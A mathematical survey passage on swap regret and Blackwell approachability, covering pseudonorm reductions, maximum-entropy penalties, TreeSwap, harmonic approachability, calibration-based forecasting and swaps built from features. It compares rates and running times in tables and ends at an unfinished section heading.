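For p ≥ 2, the bound depends only logarithmically on d. As p approaches 1, the bound grows to order √(d/T). It is not tight near p = 1, because the case p = 1 is ordinary external regret, where √((log d)/T) is possible.

The same change of norm helps when there are many constraints. *Pseudonorm Approachability and Applications to Regret Minimization* (Dann, Mansour and colleagues, 2023) considers a reinforcement-learning agent that must keep N costs below given thresholds. The agent's largest violation shrinks like √((log N)/T) instead of √(N/T). If a fairness rule sets one constraint for every pair among 100 groups, N is 4,950, and the factor that depends on N falls from about 70 to about 3.

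### Listing every swap

On the simplex with d actions, one can treat each function π from actions to actions as a separate deviation. Its coordinate is

u_π = Σᵢ pᵢ(ℓᵢ − ℓ_π(i)).

There are d^d such functions, and log(d^d) = d log d, so exponential weights give

swap regret ≤ √(2dT log d).

This bound matches the order of Blum and Mansour's and improves on the 2d√T from the Euclidean argument. For d = 100, it is about 30√T, compared with 200√T for the Euclidean bound.

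The action is easy to find once the weights θ are known. Averaging the swap functions with these weights gives a stochastic matrix Q, and the learner plays a stationary distribution, p = Qp. But for d = 100 the list of swap functions has 10²⁰⁰ entries, and a direct implementation updates every entry in each round. According to Dann and colleagues, the swap-regret algorithms of Perchet and Kwon both require this exponential amount of computation.

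### A short payoff and a pseudonorm

All the coordinates in such a list are linear functions of the same small table. If each one is bilinear in the action and the loss, coordinate i equals ⟨vᵢ, ℓ⊗p⟩ for some fixed table of coefficients vᵢ. (An extra coordinate equal to 1 again takes care of constant terms.) Dann and colleagues therefore store only the average of ℓ⊗p and move the long list into the way they measure it:

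f(x) = max(0, max over i of ⟨vᵢ, x⟩).

This f is a pseudonorm. Like a norm, it satisfies the triangle inequality and f(cx) = c f(x) for every c > 0, but f(−x) can differ from f(x), and f(x) can be zero for a nonzero x.

The new target is the cone C of tables x with ⟨vᵢ, x⟩ ≤ 0 for every i. The pseudodistance from x to C, the smallest f(x − c) over c in C, equals the old ℓ∞ distance. Subtracting any c in C from x cannot lower any ⟨vᵢ, x⟩, so f(x − c) is at least f(x), with equality at c = 0. The origin is therefore always a closest point, and the learner does not need to compute a projection.

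The directions come from the dual set, which contains every θ with ⟨θ, x⟩ ≤ f(x) for all x. This set is the convex hull of 0 and the vectors vᵢ.

1. An algorithm for online linear optimisation, which is external-regret minimisation over a convex set, picks θₜ from the dual set.
2. The learner plays a pₜ with ⟨θₜ, ℓ⊗pₜ⟩ ≤ 0 for every ℓ in L.
3. The learner observes ℓₜ and passes −ℓₜ⊗pₜ to the algorithm as its loss vector.

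The action in the second step exists whenever Blackwell's response condition holds for the original payoff. The learner's regret is again at most the regret of the algorithm that picks θₜ.

For linear swap regret, the swap p → Mp has coefficient table I − M, so choosing θₜ amounts to choosing a self-map. A fixed point of that map satisfies the condition in the second step. In this case, the method is the fixed-point reduction of Gordon and colleagues in different notation. The pseudonorm version also covers approachability problems that do not come from self-maps.

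### A rate without the number of deviations

The rate depends on the algorithm that picks θₜ. With a quadratic penalty, Dann and colleagues obtain regret of order

D · ‖P‖ · ‖L‖ · √T,

where D is the length of the longest vᵢ, and ‖P‖ and ‖L‖ are the lengths of the longest action and loss vector. The number of deviations does not appear, so it may be infinite. If all coordinates of actions and losses lie between −1 and 1 and no entry of any vᵢ exceeds λ in absolute value, the regret is at most of order λd²√T.

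This is the same kind of bound as the 4GR√T bound for response-based approachability. D, the largest norm of I − M, is at most twice the largest norm of a self-map M, and ‖P‖‖L‖ is the largest norm of ℓ⊗p. The coordinates from John's theorem therefore improve this bound too.

In Dann and colleagues' example with infinitely many deviations, a learner on the unit ball competes with every rotation and reflection Q of its actions, against losses in [−1, 1]^d. They treat D as a constant and state a regret of order √(dT). But for Q = −I, the matrix I − Q has norm 2√d, so their theorem gives only the weaker bound d√T. The deviations also include no constant maps, and every Q leaves 0 unchanged, so a learner who always plays 0 has no regret.

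To run in polynomial time, the algorithm needs three things:

- **A suitable loss set.** No loss vector has a negative coordinate, and L contains a positive multiple of each unit vector. The learner then has to check the condition on pₜ only for the d unit vectors, which gives d linear inequalities.
- **A separation oracle for P.**
- **A regret oracle.** Given a weighted list of action-loss pairs, it computes the largest total regret over all deviations.

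The regret oracle evaluates f only at tables that are nonnegative combinations of possible payoffs. Dann and colleagues therefore require ⟨θ, x⟩ ≤ f(x) only for those tables, which enlarges the dual set. The enlarged set can be unbounded, but with the quadratic penalty the algorithm never picks a θ longer than the diameter of the original set.

For general convex sets, the regret oracle is the hard condition to meet, because computing linear swap regret exactly can take exponentially many queries to P. Daskalakis and colleagues used semi-separation to build a learner that minimises this regret efficiently without being able to compute it, which Dann and colleagues had found hard to imagine a year earlier.

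### Recovering the logarithmic rate

The quadratic penalty gives only a bound of order d√T for swap regret on the simplex, because the vectors v_π have length at most √(2d), actions have length at most 1 and losses have length at most √d. To recover √(dT log d), Dann and colleagues carry the entropy penalty over to the short representation. The penalty of a point θ in the dual set is the smallest negative entropy of any distribution over deviations whose average coefficient table is θ. With this maximum-entropy penalty, the algorithm picks the same average that exponential weights over the full list of N deviations would produce, so the learner plays the same actions and has regret of order √(T log N). The algorithm runs in polynomial time if the penalty can be computed in polynomial time.

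For swap regret the penalty has a closed form. The weight of π under exponential weights is proportional to a product with one factor per action i,

exp(−η Σₜ pₜ,ᵢ ℓₜ,π(i)),

so the replacements for different actions are independent. If qᵢⱼ is the probability that i goes to j, the penalty is Σᵢⱼ qᵢⱼ log qᵢⱼ, and

qᵢⱼ is proportional to exp(−η Σₜ pₜ,ᵢ ℓₜ,ⱼ).

The learner stores d² numbers instead of d^d. In effect, it runs one copy of exponential weights per action, gives copy i each loss multiplied by pᵢ, and plays the stationary distribution of the resulting matrix. Blum and Mansour's algorithm has the same structure.

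The earlier three-action example, where the zero-loss action is 3, then 2, then 1, shows the difference from the Euclidean version. With η = 3 log 2, a loss of ⅓ halves a weight.

| Round | Euclidean swap learner | Exponential weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ |
| 2 | 0, 0, 1 | ¼, ¼, ½ |
| 3 | 0, ⅔, ⅓ | 0.20, 0.41, 0.39 |

The Euclidean learner drops any action to which no swap has positive regret, whereas exponential weights keep every action's probability positive and change it gradually.

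The same factorisation works for the cube. The learner can run one copy of exponential weights for each output coordinate and play a fixed point of the average map, so it can achieve the bound √(2dT log(2d + 2)) in polynomial time.

The better geometry depends on the action set. If P and L are both the unit ball, the Euclidean bound grows like √(dT), while the general bound for continuous exponential weights over End(P) grows like d√T, up to logarithmic factors.

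### Swaps with private information

In a Bayesian game the learner has m possible types (pieces of private information) and k actions. In a deviation, the learner can imitate another type's strategy and then replace the action chosen by that strategy. There are m^m · k^(km) combinations. Mansour, Mohri and colleagues had given a low-regret algorithm for this comparison, but it required finding a fixed point of a system of quadratic equations. The pseudonorm method with a quadratic penalty runs in polynomial time and has regret of order km√T. Listing all the combinations would give regret of order √(T(m log m + km log k)), which is smaller by a factor of roughly √(km).

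Dann and colleagues left open whether the maximum-entropy penalty can be evaluated in polynomial time here. To reach the better rate, the learner needs only the average deviation under exponential weights, not the value of the penalty. For each true type, a deviation specifies a type to imitate and a replacement for each action. The total weight is therefore a product over true types of a sum over imitated types, and each term of that sum is a product over actions of a sum over replacements. The learner can compute the average deviation from m²k² stored numbers and play its fixed point.

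### Why the equivalence can lose the optimal rate

A good norm improves the guarantee that regret minimisation gives for an approachability problem, but the result may still be far from optimal. In *Rate-Preserving Reductions for Blackwell Approachability* (2024, published at the Conference on Learning Theory in 2025), Dann, Mansour and colleagues ask when converting approachability to regret minimisation preserves the optimal rate. They consider only the maximum norm, which loses no generality. The distance to a convex set in any norm is a maximum of affine functions, one per direction, so every problem takes this form if we allow infinitely many coordinates.

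The optimal rate of a problem is the smallest constant c for which some algorithm keeps the largest total coordinate to at most c√T, up to lower-order terms, against every adversary. A reduction between two problems is tight if it converts algorithms in both directions with the same guarantee. The classical reduction of Abernethy and colleagues only converts regret minimisers into approachability algorithms.

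In the counterexample, the learner has n + 1 actions. Coordinate i of the payoff is the saving from moving all the probability on the first n actions to action i. The last action affects no coordinate, so a learner who always plays it gets a payoff of 0, and the optimal rate is 0. The classical reduction, however, requires an algorithm that picks weights over the n coordinates and has low regret against every possible payoff. These include the payoffs that arise when the learner spreads its probability evenly over the first n actions. The task is then ordinary external regret minimisation with n actions, for which every algorithm has regret of at least order √(T log n).

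The reduction thus solves a harder problem than necessary, one that includes payoffs a sensible learner would never produce. Dann and colleagues also give a version without a perfect action, since an example with one could be objected to as degenerate. In this version, the learner can choose between an ordinary regret problem and a second one with all regrets multiplied by a small ε. As ε shrinks, the ratio between the two rates grows without limit.

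The same caution applies to the fixed-point reduction, although swap regret equals external regret over End(P) in every run. A lower bound for external regret against arbitrary tables ℓ⊗p would not automatically apply to swap regret, because the reduction requires p to be a fixed point of the map just chosen. The d√T lower bound does apply to swap regret, since its adversary plays against the swap-regret learner directly.

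### Which problems reduce without loss

Every approachability problem reduces tightly to what Dann and colleagues call improper φ-regret, a more general kind of Φ-regret in which swaps may send actions outside P. Low regret is still possible if every map in the convex set Φ has a fixed point in P, and this condition is also necessary when L contains vectors in every direction. For the reduction, they label each action with one of the functions u that the learner has to keep small, and define the loss of the labelled action as −u(p, ℓ). A swap adds a second function u′ to the label, which lowers the loss by exactly u′(p, ℓ), so the largest regret equals the largest total coordinate in the original problem.

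Some improper problems are familiar ones in disguise. Suppose the regret for each swap φ counts with its own weight w. Since

w(p − φ(p)) = p − (wφ(p) − (w − 1)p),

the weighted regret is the ordinary regret for a new map that may leave P. On the simplex with three actions, for example, the constant map to action 1 with weight 2 becomes (2 − p₁, −p₂, −p₃). Let W be the largest weight. Multiplying all losses by W and using the map (w/W)φ(p) + (1 − w/W)p gives the same regret, and this map stays in P. Ignoring the weights could instead cost a factor of the largest weight divided by the smallest.

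To classify such problems, Dann and colleagues restrict attention to reductions by linear maps. Without some restriction the question is empty, because one could build an algorithm with any desired regret at or above the optimum and call it a reduction. They prove that a problem is linearly equivalent to external regret exactly when two conditions hold:

- Each map in Φ has only one fixed point in the smallest flat space (line, plane and so on) that contains P.
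- Any two maps in Φ differ by a constant.

Swap regret fails the second condition, and so does weighted external regret with unequal weights. Even with two actions, where low external regret guarantees low swap regret, no linear equivalence exists.

Other problems are not linearly equivalent to Φ-regret with any class of self-maps. In one example with three actions and losses in [0,1]³, the payoff is the cross product

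ℓ × p = (ℓ₂p₃ − ℓ₃p₂, ℓ₃p₁ − ℓ₁p₃, ℓ₁p₂ − ℓ₂p₁),

and the learner wants no coordinate of the average to be positive. A learner who knew ℓ could play probabilities proportional to it and get 0, so the target is approachable. But self-maps of the simplex preserve the sum of the probabilities. After a linear change of variables, some nonzero vector v would therefore have to be perpendicular to ℓ-independent changes p − φ(p) for all three swaps and every p. The swap behind the last coordinate changes p by (p₂, −p₁, 0), which forces v₁ = v₂ = 0, and the one behind the middle coordinate forces v₃ = 0.

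When the corners of the action set and swap class are listed, a randomised algorithm decides in polynomial time whether a linear reduction to self-maps exists. It solves linear programs to describe all candidate matrices, then tests whether a random combination of them is invertible. If no linear reduction is found, a nonlinear one may still exist.

The table compares the rates, up to constant factors, for N deviations in general and for swap regret with d actions.

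| Method | Condition for the rate | Regret | Swap regret on the simplex | Time per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | Payoff vectors have length at most G | G√T in Euclidean distance | d√T | Polynomial, using d² coordinates |
| Maximum norm with exponential weights | N deviations with bounded savings | √(T log N) | √(dT log d) | Grows with N = d^d |
| Pseudonorm with quadratic penalty | Coefficient tables have length at most D | D‖P‖‖L‖√T | d√T | Polynomial with a suitable loss set, a separation oracle and a regret oracle |
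| Pseudonorm with maximum-entropy penalty | N deviations with bounded savings | √(T log N) | √(dT log d) | Polynomial if the penalty is efficiently computable |

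## Can forecasting the losses replace the geometric step?

The d√T bound depends on a good choice of coordinates, because it measures both payoffs and self-maps by their Euclidean length. A learner could instead forecast the next loss vector and play a best response to the forecast. If the forecasts are good enough, κ̄ is close to S without any projection. Fishelson and Mohri forecast with fixed weighted averages of past losses, which removes the coordinates from the analysis, but the error shrinks only like 1/log T. Farina and Perdomo require forecasts to be only as accurate as is necessary for affine swaps. Their method keeps the √T rate, but its bound depends on coordinates again.

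### Best responses to calibrated forecasts

In each round the forecaster announces a probability distribution over loss vectors q in L. Let μₜ(q) be the probability of q in round t. As with forecasts of rain, the forecasts are calibrated if the losses that accompany each forecast q average out to q. To measure the error, let

V_q = Σₜ μₜ(q)(ℓₜ − q)

be the total deviation for the forecast q, and add up the norms of V_q over all q.

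Suppose the learner plays the average best response, pₜ = Σ_q μₜ(q) b(q). If every forecast had come true, the average payoff would have been

s = (1/T) Σₜ Σ_q μₜ(q) (q⊗b(q), q).

This point lies in S because it is an average of best-response payoffs. Subtracting it from the actual average payoff and grouping the terms by forecast gives

κ̄ − s = (1/T) Σ_q (V_q⊗b(q), V_q).

So if the calibration error grows more slowly than T, κ̄ approaches S.

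*Efficient Opportunistic Approachability* (Marinov, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) credits Foster and Vohra with the first calibrated forecasts, in 1998, and with using them to build the first algorithms for swap regret. The standard construction chooses forecasts from a grid of about (1/ε)^d points, and its average error shrinks only at the rate T^(−O(1/d)). For each fixed error ε, newer algorithms need a number of rounds polynomial in d. According to Marinov and colleagues, no calibration algorithm can make that number polynomial in both d and 1/ε. Full calibration therefore cannot give a general bound like d√T.

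### A norm that fits the payoffs

Fishelson and Mohri measure the distance to S in a tensor norm whose unit ball is the convex hull of all payoffs (ℓ⊗p, ℓ) and their negatives. Converting distance in this norm to regret introduces only a factor of 2.

For any affine self-map φ = (M, a) and any payoff κ = (ℓ⊗p, ℓ), the number ⟨(M, a), κ⟩ is the loss ⟨ℓ, φ(p)⟩. It lies between −1 and 1 because φ(p) is in P. The same bound holds on the whole unit ball, since its points are mixtures of payoffs and their negatives. The identity is also a self-map, so the inner product with (I, 0) − (M, a) is at most 2 on the unit ball. The argument used for the Frobenius norm then gives

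average linear swap regret ≤ 2 · (distance from κ̄ to S).

In the Frobenius norm, the corresponding factor was 2R, which is at least 2√d in every coordinate system. A linear change of coordinates transforms the tensor norm's unit ball and the payoffs together, so preconditioning has no effect in that norm.

On the interval [−1, 1], the payoffs and their negatives fill the square [−1, 1]², so the tensor norm of a point is its larger absolute coordinate. For κ̄ = (0, 1), the closest point of S is (−½, ½), at distance ½, and the average regret is 1. The Euclidean calculation gave an upper bound of 1.41 on this regret. For every κ̄ in the square, the regret is twice the tensor-norm distance to S.

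The tensor-norm distance from κ̄ to S is at most the average calibration error, measured in the norm whose unit ball is the convex hull of L and −L. This holds because if v is r times a mixture of loss vectors and their negatives, then (v⊗p, v) is r times the same mixture of the corresponding payoffs and their negatives, so its tensor norm is at most r.

The Pythagorean lemma works only for Euclidean lengths, so a bound on the tensor norm needs a different source of cancellation.

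### TreeSwap

TreeSwap, from *From External to Swap Regret 2.0*, and the concurrent algorithm of Peng and Rubinstein were the first to give up some accuracy for a much better dependence on dimension. Both minimise swap regret on the simplex. TreeSwap runs external-regret algorithms on D time scales. The action at the first level changes every T/M rounds, at the second every T/M² rounds, and so on down to level D, where it changes every round, so T = M^D. Each time the action at one level changes, the level below starts a fresh external-regret algorithm. The learner plays the average of the D current actions.

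Consider a block of rounds in which one level holds the action x, and let φ be a swap. Within the block, the next level runs a complete external-regret algorithm of M steps, and φ(x) is one of the fixed actions it competes with. If e is the average external regret after M steps, the next level's average loss in the block is at most that of φ(x) plus e. The gain from applying φ at one level is therefore at most the gain from moving down a level, plus e. When we add these gains over all levels, the intermediate losses cancel, and

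average swap regret ≤ 2/D + e.

With d actions, exponential weights give e ≤ √(2(log d)/M). If we set D = 4/ε and M = 8(log d)/ε² and ignore rounding, the average swap regret is at most ε after (8(log d)/ε²)^(4/ε) rounds.

This argument uses only that φ is affine and maps P into itself, so it also works for linear swap regret on other convex sets. If P and L are both unit balls, gradient descent has e ≤ 1/√M. The learner then needs (4/ε²)^(4/ε) rounds, regardless of the dimension.

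Other approachability problems may have no self-maps for the external-regret algorithms to compete with. Fishelson and Mohri wanted a method that would also cover these problems, and arrived at averaging both before and after the best response. They say the AI model Gemini 3 Deep Think then replaced the tree with simpler weights and supplied much of the analysis.

### Harmonic approachability

The resulting algorithm uses the weights 1, 1/3, 1/5, … twice, each time scaled to sum to 1.

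1. In round 1, play any action.
2. After round s, average the losses ℓₛ, ℓₛ₋₁, …, ℓ₁ with these weights, the latest loss having the largest. Call the average qₛ, and store a best response bₛ = b(qₛ).
3. In round t, play the average of the stored responses bₜ₋₁, bₜ₋₂, …, b₁ with the same weights.

The algorithm needs no step size, horizon or norm. In the earlier three-action example, where the zero-loss action is 3, then 2, then 1, it proceeds as follows.

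| After round | Forecast q | Best response | Probabilities in the next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | 3 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 2 | (1, ¼, ¾) | 2 | 0, ¾, ¼ |
| 3 | (0.35, 0.78, 0.87) | 1 | 0.65, 0.22, 0.13 |

The learner needs both averages. Without the second, a learner on the interval [−1, 1] would always play −1 or 1. The adversary could then choose ℓ = p, and the learner would lose 1 in every round, whereas always playing 0 would lose nothing. Without the first, the learner would respond to individual losses and ignore their size. If the losses repeat the pattern 0.1, 0.1, −1, two thirds of the stored responses are −1 and one third are 1, so in the long run the learner plays about −⅓. Always playing 1 would be better by about 0.36 per round.

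Harmonic weights resemble the tree because they treat all time scales alike. Losses one to two rounds old have about as much total weight as those 100 to 200 rounds old.

The running time is modest. Because the weights depend only on age, a fast Fourier transform computes all the averages over T rounds in O(dT log² T) operations, plus one best response per round. But the memory grows with T, whereas response-based approachability stores only one table of d² + d numbers.

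### Where the logarithm comes from

Let s be the average of the payoffs (qₛ⊗bₛ, qₛ) over all stored forecasts. It lies in S. Each response bₛ appears in κ̄ together with the losses that came after it, because the learner went on playing it. It appears in s together with the losses up to round s, because they make up the forecast qₛ. In the difference κ̄ − s, the earlier and later losses therefore have opposite signs. With h_T = 1 + 1/3 + … + 1/(2T − 1), which is about ½ log T + 0.98,

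T(κ̄ − s) ≈ (1/h_T) Σₜ,ₛ (ℓₜ⊗bₛ, ℓₜ) / (2(t − s) − 1).

The approximation replaces the separate scaling factors of the rounds by h_T.

The absolute weights in the double sum add up to order T log T, so without cancellation there would be no useful bound. Let ψ be the smallest number such that the double sum never exceeds ψT in the tensor norm, for any T, any losses in L and any actions in P. Fishelson and Mohri state the guarantee as

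distance from κ̄ to S = O(ψ/log T).

Keeping track of the constants in their proof gives the explicit bound (1 + ψ)/h_T.

When L is the Euclidean unit ball, ψ is at most π/2. The array of weights 1/(2(t − s) − 1) is a discrete Hilbert transform, which multiplies the Euclidean norm of a sequence by at most π/2, regardless of the number of terms. To bound the tensor norm, it is enough to bound every linear function that is between −1 and 1 on the payoffs. Such a function has the form ⟨ℓ, Wp + w⟩, and the vector Wp + w has norm at most 1 because L contains a unit vector in every direction. The sequence of losses and the sequence of these vectors each have norm at most √T, so the double sum is at most (π/2)T.

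For other sets ψ can be larger. The table gives its order of growth and the resulting number of rounds for average regret ε.

| Sets | ψ | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| P or L is a Euclidean ball | Constant | exp(O(1/ε)) |
| P and L are both cubes | Constant | exp(O(1/ε)) |
| P is the simplex and L is a cube, or P is a cube and L its polar | At most log d | d^(O(1/ε)) |
| P is a symmetric polytope with m pairs of opposite faces and L is its polar | At most log m | m^(O(1/ε)) |
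| Any P and L | At most √d | exp(O(√d/ε)) |

When P and L are both cubes, the coordinates of ℓ must be at most 1/d in absolute value to keep |⟨ℓ, p⟩| ≤ 1, so L is much smaller than the polar of P. The bound for arbitrary sets uses John's theorem again, but only in the proof. A logarithmic bound cannot hold for all sets, because Fishelson and Mohri construct a polar pair for which ψ is at least of order d^(1/3).

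Different weights would not help much. For the corresponding bound in calibration, it has been proved that no other fixed weights improve on the harmonic ones by more than a constant factor, whatever the forecast set and norm.

### Is it faster than d²/ε² rounds?

Response-based approachability takes on the order of d²/ε² rounds to reach average linear swap regret ε. Where ψ grows like log d, harmonic approachability needs d^(C/ε) rounds for some constant C, which is smaller only if C/ε is below 2. On the simplex, TreeSwap needs even fewer rounds, a power of log d. For linear swap regret, the important case is constant ψ, where the number of rounds harmonic approachability needs does not depend on d.

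Even then the constants are large. Fishelson and Mohri prove that the calibration error is at most ε after exp(18γ/ε) rounds, where γ is the analogue of ψ for calibration and is at most π/2 on the unit ball. Average regret ε requires calibration error ε/2, so the bound becomes exp(18π/ε) rounds. The direct bound is much better, giving average regret of at most (2 + π)/h_T when L is the unit ball. The table shows how large d must be before the number of rounds from each bound falls below 16d(d+1)/ε², which suffices for response-based approachability on any symmetric set.

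| ε | Rounds from the calibration bound | Required d | Rounds from the direct bound | Required d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 × 10²⁴ | 5 × 10¹¹ | 4,100 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 10⁴⁹ | 5 × 10²³ | 1.2 × 10⁸ | 1,400 |
| 0.1 | 4 × 10²⁴⁵ | 2 × 10¹²¹ | 6 × 10⁴³ | 2 × 10²⁰ |

The largest possible average regret is 2, so ε = 1 is a weak guarantee. If P is also the unit ball, response-based approachability needs only 32d/ε² rounds. Even with the direct bound, the dimension-free rate improves on this only when d exceeds about 940,000 for ε = 0.5 and about 2 × 10⁴⁰ for ε = 0.1. These are worst-case bounds, and the algorithm may do better on particular sequences, but as a proven guarantee at moderate accuracy, the dimension-free rate is only of theoretical interest.

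The dimension-free rate does not contradict the d√T lower bound. That bound applies when T is at least of order d⁴, so the average regret d/√T is at most of order 1/d. Harmonic approachability needs a number of rounds exponential in d to guarantee average regret 1/d, even if ψ is constant, and after that many rounds d/√T is exponentially small. On the product set used to prove the lower bound, the available bound on ψ is also of order log d. When L is a ball, the dimension-free rate does show that order d²/ε² rounds are not necessary at fixed accuracy.

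Harmonic approachability has a larger advantage on problems with very many possible labels. In orthant calibration, the learner labels each round with one of the 2^d patterns of d plus and minus signs, and the average outcome over the rounds with a given label should have that label's signs. An algorithm with one regret minimiser per label needs order 2^d(log d)/ε² rounds, while harmonic approachability needs d^(O(1/ε)).

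### When the adversary uses only some of its losses

Each harmonic forecast is an average of past losses, so if the adversary's losses all lie in a convex subset Q of L, the forecasts do too. The average payoff then approaches the smaller target made from best responses to losses in Q alone, even though the learner does not know Q. Marinov and colleagues study this property, called opportunistic approachability. Response-based approachability does not guarantee it, because its fictitious loss ℓ* can be anywhere in L.

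A logarithmic rate can be improved here. When all payoffs have Euclidean length at most 1, Marinov and colleagues bring the average payoff within order √d · T^(−1/4) of the smaller target, in polynomial time and without calibrated forecasts. They also achieve a rate of d^(1/3) T^(−1/3) with an algorithm that may take exponential time. It is not known whether the usual 1/√T rate is possible in high dimensions.

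### Testing only what the swaps need

Calibration can be restated as a set of tests. A test h assigns a vector h(q) to each forecast q, and its result is

Σₜ Σ_q μₜ(q) ⟨h(q), ℓₜ − q⟩.

The calibration error is the largest result over all tests of bounded size. Multicalibration requires a small result only for tests in a chosen class. It began as a definition of algorithmic fairness, in which the tests can also depend on features of the person the forecast is about.

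For each self-map φ, Farina and Perdomo use the test

h_φ(q) = b(q) − φ(b(q)),

which is the change in action that φ would make after the forecast q. If the learner plays the average best response, the regret for an affine φ is

Σₜ Σ_q μₜ(q) ⟨ℓₜ, h_φ(q)⟩ = Σₜ Σ_q μₜ(q) ⟨ℓₜ − q, h_φ(q)⟩ + Σₜ Σ_q μₜ(q) ⟨q, h_φ(q)⟩.

The last sum is at most zero because b(q) has the smallest loss against q. So linear swap regret is at most the largest result over the tests h_φ, and the forecasts only need to be accurate on those tests.

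To pass a whole class of tests, the forecaster combines an online learning algorithm with a subroutine:

1. The online algorithm picks a test hₜ from the class.
2. The forecaster announces a distribution μₜ for which Σ_q μₜ(q)⟨hₜ(q), ℓ − q⟩ ≤ ε for every ℓ in L.
3. After observing ℓₜ, the online algorithm receives the results of all the tests in this round as gains.

The second step is an expected variational inequality, which has a solution for every ε > 0. A forecaster who knew ℓ could make the sum zero by announcing q = ℓ. The sum is linear in the distribution μ and affine in ℓ, so by the minimax theorem the forecaster can keep the sum at or below ε without knowing ℓ. The total for the chosen tests therefore grows by at most ε per round, and the total for any other test in the class exceeds it by at most the online algorithm's regret.

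Expected variational inequalities take the place of fixed points in the reduction of Gordon and colleagues. They have solutions for every bounded test, whereas an affine map may have no fixed point in P. The forecaster can therefore replace the tests for End(P) with a larger class that is easier to handle, such as all tests h(q) = Nb(q) + c with ‖(N, c)‖ ≤ 2R.

On the interval [−1, 1], for example, the larger class may include the test for the earlier map φ(p) = p + 1, even though no learner can always have low regret against φ. The test is the constant −1, and passing it only means that the forecasts do not add up to much more than the losses. Passing does not imply low regret here, because φ leaves the interval and the sum of ⟨q, h_φ(q)⟩ can therefore be positive.

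### The same inequality as response-based approachability

With a quadratic penalty, the online algorithm in this reduction gives defensive forecasting, a method that Vovk, Takemura and Shafer introduced in 2005. Applied to the tests for affine swaps, it stores

U = Σ (κ − s), where s = Σ_q μ(q)(q⊗b(q), q).

Let A be the matrix part of U and c its vector part. In each round the forecaster solves the expected variational inequality for the test h(q) = Ab(q) + c. Written in terms of payoffs, the inequality is

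⟨U, κ − s⟩ ≤ ε for every ℓ in L.

Apart from ε, this is the condition behind response-based approachability, and s is again a point of S. To satisfy it, the response-based learner solves a minimax game to find an action and one fictitious loss, while the forecaster finds a distribution over fictitious losses and plays the average of the best responses to them.

The interval example shows why one forecast may not be enough. After four rounds, the response-based learner had U = (3, −1) and played ⅓. The test is h(q) = 3b(q) − 1, which is −4 for positive q and 2 for negative q. No single forecast keeps h(q)(ℓ − q) near zero or below for every ℓ. But if the forecaster announces a tiny positive forecast with probability ⅓ and a tiny negative one with probability ⅔, the terms with ℓ cancel on average. The average best response is ⅓·(−1) + ⅔·1 = ⅓, the same action as before.

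The general guarantee that Farina and Perdomo give for defensive forecasting is a test's norm times the square root of the summed squared payoff errors plus 1. The test for an affine self-map has norm at most 2R, and no difference κ − s is longer than 2G, so

linear swap regret ≤ 2R√(4G²T + 1).

With losses scaled to |⟨ℓ, p⟩| ≤ 1 and a symmetric P in John's position, this is at most 2√d · √(4(d + 1)T + 1), or about 4d√T. The response-based algorithm of Anagnostides and colleagues achieves the same bound, including the leading constant. This improves on the d⁴√T of Daskalakis and colleagues by a factor of order d³. Forecasting thus replaces the projection and the search through End(P), but the 4d√T bound still needs preconditioning.

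The subroutine is also harder to solve than an ordinary minimax game, because the best response b(q) can jump as q changes. An ellipsoid-type algorithm finds a suitable distribution in time polynomial in d and log(1/ε), given an oracle for L. A simpler solver runs online gradient descent on the forecasts and needs order 1/ε² steps for a test of fixed size. An error of order G² per round is small enough, since it adds only order G²T to the squared length of U. As U grows, the simpler solver needs up to order T steps per round to reach this error, as the simulation method does for the response-based game.

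## What happens when the swaps may be nonlinear?

In the square of two yes-or-no choices, the swap (x, y) → (xy, y) means "make the first choice only if you would also have made the second". No affine map can do this. Response-based approachability can handle such swaps if the learner plays probability distributions over P instead of single points. The method does not extend to all functions from P to P, and the known results for that harder problem mostly use other methods.

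### Swaps built from features

Let m be a feature map, which turns each action p into a list of D numbers. The class Φᵐ contains every self-map of P that has the form

φ(p) = M·m(p)

for some d×D matrix M. The number of entries, k = dD, measures the size of the class. Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues (2025), in *Learning and Computation of Φ-Equilibria at the Frontier of Tractability*, studied the case in which k is at most polynomial in d, so these swaps are said to have polynomial dimension.

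If m(p) lists the coordinates of p and a 1, Φᵐ is End(P). For swaps of degree 2 in two dimensions, the features are

m(x, y) = (x, y, x², xy, y², 1).

Here D = 6 and k = 12, whereas k = 6 for affine maps. The matrix of the swap (x, y) → (xy, y) has rows (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0). For d = 100, k grows from 10,100 for affine maps to 515,100 for degree 2 and about 17.7 million for degree 3.

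The loss after a swap φ(p) = M·m(p) is ⟨ℓ, M·m(p)⟩ = ⟨M, ℓ⊗m(p)⟩. This is linear in M even when φ is not linear in p, so the average of ℓ⊗m(p) determines the regret for every swap in Φᵐ. The target set is the convex hull of the payoffs ℓ⊗m(b(ℓ)). Every point in this set has zero regret for the same reason as in the linear case.

### Where the minimax theorem fails

The response-based learner would now have to solve the game with payoff ⟨ℓ, U·m(p)⟩, where U is the running sum of differences between actual payoffs and points in the target set. This payoff is linear in ℓ but no longer affine in p, so moving first can be a disadvantage.

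Suppose P is the square [−1, 1]², L is its polar set, and U is such that

U·m(x, y) = (x, x² − ½).

The largest payoff over L is the larger of |x| and |x² − ½|. No single action makes both zero, and the best choice, x ≈ 0.37, leaves a largest payoff of about 0.37. A learner who saw ℓ first could always bring the payoff to 0 or below.

Now let the learner choose x = 1/√2 or x = −1/√2 with equal probability. The average of x is 0 and the average of x² is ½, so the expected payoff is 0 for every ℓ. In general, the expected payoff is linear in the distribution μ, and the minimax theorem holds again. The expected payoff depends on μ only through the average of m(p), and a distribution on at most D points can produce any such average.

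### The algorithm with distributions

Anagnostides and colleagues change the linear algorithm in only two places: the learner picks a distribution, and features replace actions in the payoff. In each round the learner finds optimal strategies μ and ℓ* for the game

min over μ, max over ℓ in L of the expected value of ⟨ℓ, U·m(p)⟩, with p drawn from μ.

It plays μ, observes the actual loss ℓ and adds κ − s to U as before, where now

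κ = ℓ⊗(average of m(p) under μ) and s = ℓ*⊗m(b(ℓ*)).

The proof for the linear case carries over and gives

regret ≤ 4√T × (largest ‖m(p)‖ × largest ‖ℓ‖) × (largest ‖M‖).

The regret here compares the learner's expected loss with the expected loss after φ replaces each point the learner might draw. For m(p) = (p, 1), the formula reduces to the linear bound 4GR√T.

### Why single points are hard to find

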